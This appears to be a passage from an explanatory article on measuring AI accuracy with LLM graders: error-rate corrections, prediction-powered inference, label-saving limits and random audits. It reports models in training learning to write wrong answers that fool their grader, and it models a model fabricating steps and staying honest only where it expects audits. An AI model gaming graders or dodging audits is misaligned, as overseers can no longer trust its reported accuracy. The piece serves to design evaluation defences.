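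### Old and borrowed error rates

The correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose the company measures them and then trains the model with the grader's verdict as the reward. The model learns to write wrong chains that pass, and specificity falls from 50% to 30%. If the pass rate is still 80%, the true rate is 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%, but anyone using the old specificity would still report 67%.

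Real graders can change by much more than this. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school mathematics, using verdicts from graders that had no reference answers. In one case the grader's false acceptance rate rose from 27% to 86%. Its pass rate on a separate set of problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of right answers fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger grader from the same family, the false acceptance rate rose from 16% to 47% and the share of right answers stayed at 33%.

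Such a large drift isn't inevitable. The grader in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives a probability that each answer is right. While a model trained on its scores, the average score never exceeded the model's true accuracy, even though the model's answers kept changing. But establishing this required an answer key.

A provider can also change a grader by updating it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the grader regularly regrade a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. If the grades shift, the grader must have changed, because the cases haven't. This test can't detect the problem in Wang's experiments, where the grader stayed the same and the model learned to write answers that fooled it. Detecting that problem requires new checked cases from the current model.

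A grader's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's either. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades from Mistral Large put it 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates for Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader had passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the correction increased the error and wrongly suggested that Qwen was clearly better.

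Fiedler therefore recommends that evaluation reports state whether scores are corrected, how many checked cases the correction uses and which model those cases came from. Reports should also give the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when those figures are poor. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluations either treat grades as the truth or use rough fixes, such as asking the grader several times.

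### Combining many grades with a few checks

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe another correction, which doesn't need the two error rates separately. It subtracts the average amount by which the grades overstate the truth in a random sample of checked cases:

estimate = pass rate on all cases − (pass rate on checked cases − true rate on checked cases)

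Suppose the company checks 200 of its 10,000 decisions and finds that 136, or 68%, are right. The grader passed 164 of the 200, or 82%, so it overstated the true rate by 14 points. Subtracting those 14 points from the grader's 80% pass rate on all 10,000 decisions gives an estimate of 66%. This is lower than 68% because the grader passed a slightly larger share of the sample than of all the decisions, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average.

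The method works with any machine-learning predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 449 human labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, but only 189 when they also used a computer's classifications. The reduction was smaller in a study of gene activity, from 900 labels to 764. In all their examples, treating the predictions as the truth gave a confidence interval that missed the right value.

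If the grades are poor, this estimate can be less precise than the checked cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the grades a weight, λ:

estimate = true rate on checked cases + λ × (pass rate on all cases − pass rate on checked cases)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grades. For the refund grader, the best weight is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 66.7%. The table compares the methods for this grader, using 200 randomly chosen checks and ignoring the small uncertainty in the overall pass rate.

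| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | ±10.4 points |
| Checked cases alone | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±5.5 points |

Ignoring the grader gives a better estimate here than using the 200 checks to measure its error rates and then correcting its pass rate with Rogan and Gladen's formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than that formula with large samples, if the checked cases come from the same population as the rest.

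That proviso is the reason to keep the older formula. Lee and colleagues point out that it still works if the share of right answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates don't. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the grader's overstatement, which depends on that share. The refund grader overstates the true rate by 13 points when 67% of decisions are right, but by only half a point when 90% are. If the company's model improved and the grader's error rates stayed the same, subtracting last year's 13 points would make the model look much worse than it is.

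### How much labelling a grader can save

In the refund example, 200 checks combined with the grades give about the same precision as 278 checks without them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much grades can help. If the grader's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right, no unbiased method can reduce the number of checked labels needed for a given precision by more than half, however many grades it uses.

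The theorem assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, checked cases drawn at random, and a method that uses only the verdicts and the labels. Then the verdicts can make a set of labels as informative as a set at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as large, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. For a grader that passes right answers more often than wrong ones, ρ² can't exceed 1/2. To see why, let a be the share of all answers that are right and passed, b the share that are right and rejected, c the share that are wrong and passed, and d the share that are wrong and rejected.

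1. The agreement rate is a + d and the score is a + b. If the first is no higher than the second, d is no larger than b, so at least half of the answers that the grader rejects are right.
2. The squared correlation is ρ² = (ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].
3. Removing c makes the top larger and the bottom smaller, so ρ² is at most [a / (a + b)] × [d / (b + d)].
4. The first factor is at most 1 and, by step 1, the second is at most 1/2. So ρ² is at most 1/2, and the labels stretch by a factor of at most 2.

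A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a grader saves any labels. If a model is right 95% of the time, a grader that passes a random 95% of its answers will agree with the truth on about 90% of them. Its pass rate will be correct on average, but ρ is zero, so the grades save no labels.

The limit matters most for new models, which are often better than the models available to grade them. It is looser when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, prediction-powered inference could make a set of labels as informative as one up to 8 times larger. In their experiments with pass-or-fail grades, the gain was more than twofold only when strong models graded a much weaker one.

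Newer models still rarely reduce the number of human labels needed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models graded one another on multiple-choice questions. With Rogan and Gladen's formula, only 6 of the 56 pairings would need fewer human labels than checking random answers directly. In the best pairing, GPT-5.5 grading the small Llama-3.1-8B, each human label was as informative as 1.45 labels from direct checking. Claude Sonnet 5 gave correct verdicts on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but measuring its error rates would take four times as many labels as direct checking. No pairing saved labels on a second benchmark, which includes images. Weighted prediction-powered inference would avoid needing more labels than direct checking, but it wouldn't improve a poor grader.

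Grouping answers by the model's stated confidence before sampling can also make direct checking more precise, with little extra work. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers this way, then checked a random sample from each group in proportion to the group's size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample. Checking the same number from each group raised the error to 4.6 points. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, since it only determines the groups.

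### What a random audit shows

An audit checks a random selection of cases and can work without a grader. Suppose the company checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n checks with no errors put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. If one of the 300 decisions is wrong, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

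The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of claims. Three hundred checks measure the error rate about as precisely for ten million decisions as for 10,000, though a 1% error rate would mean 100,000 wrong decisions instead of 100. An audit measures only how common errors are, so it can't show whether the model misread a particular customer's postmark.

The calculation assumes that the checks find every error. If an auditor misses half of them, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 2%. If every auditor reads a smudged 17 as 13, the audit puts no upper limit on how often that kind of error occurs. The company must also pick the cases at random, because 300 clean checks on clearly printed postmarks give little evidence about smudged ones.

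A grader can help choose which cases to check, as long as every case has a known chance of selection above zero. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such an audit needs valid human labels but no correct model of the grader's errors. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method with human labels on 5% to 15% of cases. The confidence intervals remained valid even when the graders were biased or shared most of their errors. Better graders only reduced the number of labels needed. The method also lets auditors look at results as they arrive and stop once the estimate is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable when auditors do this.

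### Audits as a deterrent

An audit can also change what the author writes. Suppose a fabricated step gains 1 if nobody detects it and costs 9 if somebody does, compared with honest work, which earns 0. If the company audits a share q of cases and always finds the fabrication, the average reward for fabricating is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q

This is negative when q is above 10%. If an audit finds a fabrication only with probability f, the average becomes 1 − 10qf, so the company has to audit more cases.

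| Chance that an audit finds the fabrication | Audit rate needed, detected fabrication costs 9 | Audit rate needed, detected fabrication costs 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | Impossible | 20% |

Deterrence therefore requires auditing a fixed share of cases, which measuring an error rate does not. At a 10% audit rate, 10,000 claims require 1,000 checks, and ten million claims require a million. A larger penalty reduces the number of checks needed, but it also makes false accusations more harmful, and an auditor who can't tell a fabrication from an honest misreading will punish both.

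The author must also respond to expected reward. A model in training can do this without calculating the odds, but the average reward can be hard to detect. At an audit rate of 11%, fabricating loses 0.1 on average, while each fabricated answer earns either 1 or −9. The average loss is only as large as its standard error after nearly 1,000 fabricated answers. At an audit rate of 20%, the average loss is 1 and reaches that point after 16 answers.

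The author also mustn't be able to predict which cases the company will audit, or it could be honest only in those. If some fabrications are harder to find, training will discourage the ones that are easy to find but still reward the rest. The company might then detect fewer fabrications while f falls, so it has to keep measuring f, for example by planting known fabrications and counting how many the auditors catch.
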